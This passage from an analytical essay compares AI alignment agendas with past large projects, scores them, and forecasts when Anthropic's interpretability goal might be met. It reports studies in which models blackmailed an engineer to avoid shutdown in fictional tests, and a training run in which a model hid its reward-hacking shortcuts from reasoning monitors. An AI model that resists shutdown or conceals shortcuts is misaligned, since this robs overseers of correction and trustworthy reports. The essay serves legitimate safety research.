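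## How alignment agendas compare with the three fields

Some alignment experiments are as short as those in sequencing, but alignment research has no unit of progress that can be counted like bases of DNA. The genome centres knew how many bases they had left to sequence, and one centre could check another's work by sequencing the same DNA again. Alignment researchers have to infer from a limited set of tests how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested.

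Most of their work belongs to one of four kinds of agenda:

- Interpretability researchers try to work out a model's aims and plans from its internal activity. If they could do this reliably, developers could catch a dangerous model even when its behaviour looked fine.
- Oversight researchers look for ways to check the work of AI systems that are more capable than the people checking it. Their methods usually rely on other AI systems, for example to point out errors.
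- Training for good values aims to make a model behave well even in situations nobody thought to test. Developers train it on examples, explanations and principles, and then see how far the good behaviour spreads.
- Theorists try to prove that a system will stay within stated limits, or to work out what terms like "goal" and "agent" mean precisely. They hope for results that still apply when AI is much more capable.

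### Scoring the agendas

The table scores each agenda, as of December 2026, on the eight features used for the older plans. The scores refer to the full aim of making AI systems safe even when they are far more capable than today's. A dash again means there is no clear funding plan to compare with.

| Feature | Interpretability | Oversight | Good values | Guarantees and theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
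| Working method | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Goal tracked | no | no | no | partly |
| Repeated units | partly | no | partly | no |
| Short trials | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Funding | – | no | – | – |
| Pressure | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Revision | yes | no | partly | yes |
| Control | partly | partly | yes | no |

Interpretability tools have found planted flaws and hidden test awareness, so the method partly works. The millions of features researchers have identified in models look like repeated units, but one feature is little use alone, and each new model has a new set. Lindsey's team and the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda have both revised their plans, and people investigating real incidents want results now. But other teams decide what the next model will be like. Researchers also disagree about how reliable the tools can become. Amodei expects something like an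 MRI scan, while Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI.

Until more capable AI systems exist, researchers can test methods for overseeing them only on substitutes. These tests are quick. In one kind, a weak AI model takes the human's role and supervises the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier project in which Claude looked for better ways to do this. Companies want oversight because they already let AI do work that people have little time to check. The scores for funding and revision are based on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which apparently never got its promised computing power and which OpenAI dissolved instead of giving it a new plan.

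The main dispute about oversight is whether checking work stays easier than doing it. Jan Leike has long argued that it usually does, so people with AI assistance could supervise systems that outperform them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more cautious in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, citing an argument that automated alignment research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through.

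Training for good values ties with interpretability for the best scores. It works fairly well on current models, which Hubinger considers mostly well aligned, and developers can apply it themselves to models their customers want to be reliable. They can also fix one kind of failure at a time, and each fix is useful. Researchers disagree about how far good behaviour spreads. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of training improved behaviour in very different situations. Seven months later Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

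Theory has no working method for anything like a modern AI system. It gets a "partly" for short trials and for tracking the goal because computers can check proofs, though they can't check whether the mathematics fits the real system. Companies can sell models without a proof, and even a successful theorist would need those companies to build systems that the proof covers. Wentworth and some of his readers disagree about whether the theory is advancing.

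A working method, repeated units and short trials were the features most closely associated with success in the older plans. The plans for sequencing the genome and shrinking chip features had all three, but none of the four alignment agendas clearly does. Interpretability and training for good values come closest, and I would place them between the $1,000 genome and laser ignition. Theory looks more like the 1976 fusion plan.

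The scores would be much higher for a smaller milestone, such as removing one known fault from an existing model. Training would then earn a "yes" for all three features, and a schedule would probably hold.

### Better test scores

Alignment tests are proxy measures, and two studies from 2026 show how misleading their scores can be.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To reduce this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI did not take the harmful action. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent,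 and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 percent.

That result would have met a roadmap milestone of "below 5 percent on this test". But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had already used it on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

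A different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, did better. The model trained on it reached the same low rate on the blackmail test with 1/28 as much text, and it also did best in the audits. This is good evidence that the effects of training can extend beyond its examples. It also suggests keeping the tests for alignment milestones out of the training data. But the audits are only a broader set of tests, and a model could pass them and fail somewhere else.

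Google's example involves shortcuts, meaning ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's longer safety report:

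- words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning
- signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common
- the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who counted only the mentions would have reported a large improvement. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but Google uses it to explain why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

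Chipmakers' node names were misleading too, but anyone who doubted a "5 nm" label could measure the metal lines. Alignment researchers don't yet have an equivalent measurement, although interpretability may eventually provide one.

### Faster research on both sides

Alignment experiments can take very little time and computing power. Chen and colleagues trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip in each trial. At that speed, 210 trials in a row would take less than five days, whereas the laser ignition campaign took about three years to use 210 targets.

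AI systems also ran the trials. Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable faults to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, an agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and looked for improvements. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The 28 experienced researchers who attempted the same task did worse than the best agents, though each researcher had at most eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

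The same kind of help also speeds up development of the systems that need aligning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

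Other companies may not have sped up as much. In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although it said some parts were becoming automated.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, speeding up labour alone by a factor of *x* speeds up discovery by √*x*, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. She rounds this up to about ten because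 the easy ideas run out sooner.

Would alignment research speed up as much? It depends on how much of the work has a reliable score, because the clearest evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Suppose the remaining alignment work would take ten years at the old pace, and dangerous systems were also ten years away. AI then doubles the pace of general progress, so those systems arrive in five years. If half of the alignment work has a reliable score and AI speeds up that half tenfold, while the rest still depends on human judgement and goes no faster, alignment takes

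5 ÷ 10 + 5 = 5.5 years

and finishes six months too late. If 80 percent of the work has a reliable score, alignment takes 2.8 years and finishes with more than two years to spare.

Nobody knows the real share. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks and contrast these with harder problems, such as overseeing more capable systems. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can measure common failures. I therefore expect alignment to gain less from AI than general progress does, unless companies give it a larger share of their AI labour. Proofs are an exception because a computer can check them, so theorists who already know what they want to prove may gain a lot.

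### Differences from all the older cases

Unlike the older projects, an alignment agenda has a deadline that depends mostly on other people's progress. If a dangerous capability would have arrived at the end of 2027 at the old pace, and that pace doubled in October 2025, the remaining 26 months would shrink to 13 and the capability would arrive around November 2026. An alignment team that met its 2027 deadline exactly would have a slip ratio of 1 but still be more than a year late.

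Forecasts of this moving deadline have also been poor. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Mowshowitz also points out that companies or governments could delay the deadline by slowing development. The fusion planners had no comparable option, since nothing they could postpone would have made a late reactor arrive in time.

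Alignment researchers also study something that changes, and their methods can stop working when models change. The human genome was the same in 2003 as in 1990, so the centres never had to redo finished work for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the blackmail on gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not for agents that use tools and act by themselves. The fixes that carried over to models 4.7 times larger are evidence that not everything has to be redone, although new generations of models differ in more than size.

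Finally, an alignment failure might be impossible to correct. When laser ignition failed in 2012, the physicists studied the failure and kept firing for another ten years. Anthropic could likewise learn from the blackmail because it happened in fictional test scenarios. But if a system could resist correction or do irreversible harm, people might not be able to try again.

### Is alignment ordinary engineering?

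Most large developers treat alignment as an engineering problem that they can solve by trial and error. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, assumes that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so researchers can test methods on each generation of models and improve them for the next. Leike has argued similarly for working iteratively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, rejects this. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that people have to succeed on the first critical try, the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but expects many of the methods they develop to fail on the dangerous one because it will differ in important ways.

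Hubinger's view lies in between. He reproduces a graph by Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of past achievements, on a scale from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to impossible. Hubinger thinks alignment would be near the easy end if developers only had to train away faults that are easy to see. He worries because the hardest problems, such as overseeing systems smarter than people, have barely arisen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise says that one's opinion of Anthropic should depend on whether the problems are within reach of its methods. If they are far out of reach, he thinks "things look rather grim for everyone".

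The 2026 studies favour the engineering view for current models. Anthropic found a serious fault, worked out its probable cause and largely removed it in about a year. But trial and error works only if people can see the errors, and in Google's training run the model became less open about its shortcuts as it took more of them. Even if the engineering view is right, the work may not finish on time. Trial and error achieved laser ignition, but it took about four times as long as the managers had allowed for the experiments.

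### Forecasting Anthropic's interpretability goal

Anthropic's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 shows how much a forecast depends on the reference class. From the end of April 2025, when Amodei published the goal, to the end of 2027 is 32 months. Multiplying this by the slip ratio of a past project gives a date:

| Reference class | Slip ratio | Months from April 2025 | Forecast |
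|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome sequence | 0.83 | 27 | July 2027 |
| $1,000 genome, most lenient reading | 1.2 | 38 | July 2028 |
| Median of the seven older plans with ratios | 2.0 | 64 | August 2030 |
| ITER's first operation, if it starts in 2034 | 2.8 | 90 | October 2032 |

The first and last dates are more than five years apart, almost twice the length of the original plan. The calculation uses no information about interpretability except the dates of the goal. The result depends almost entirely on which project the forecaster thinks it resembles.

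I think the later dates are more realistic. Interpretability lacks the genome project's countable units and clear definition of "finished". With its quick trials and incomplete method, it is most like laser ignition, which also had a ratio of 2.8. Amodei's own bet on a reliable diagnostic tool between 2030 and 2035 fits the last two rows much better than the first two. A ratio from a single project is still weak evidence, particularly when that project involved construction and had a ten-year plan rather than one of less than three years.

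AI could shorten the wait. If it doubled the pace of interpretability research from December 2026, the 71 months left in the ITER-based forecast would shrink to about 35, moving the date to November 2029. That is still almost two years after the end of 2027, and by then faster research would probably also have produced models that are harder to inspect.
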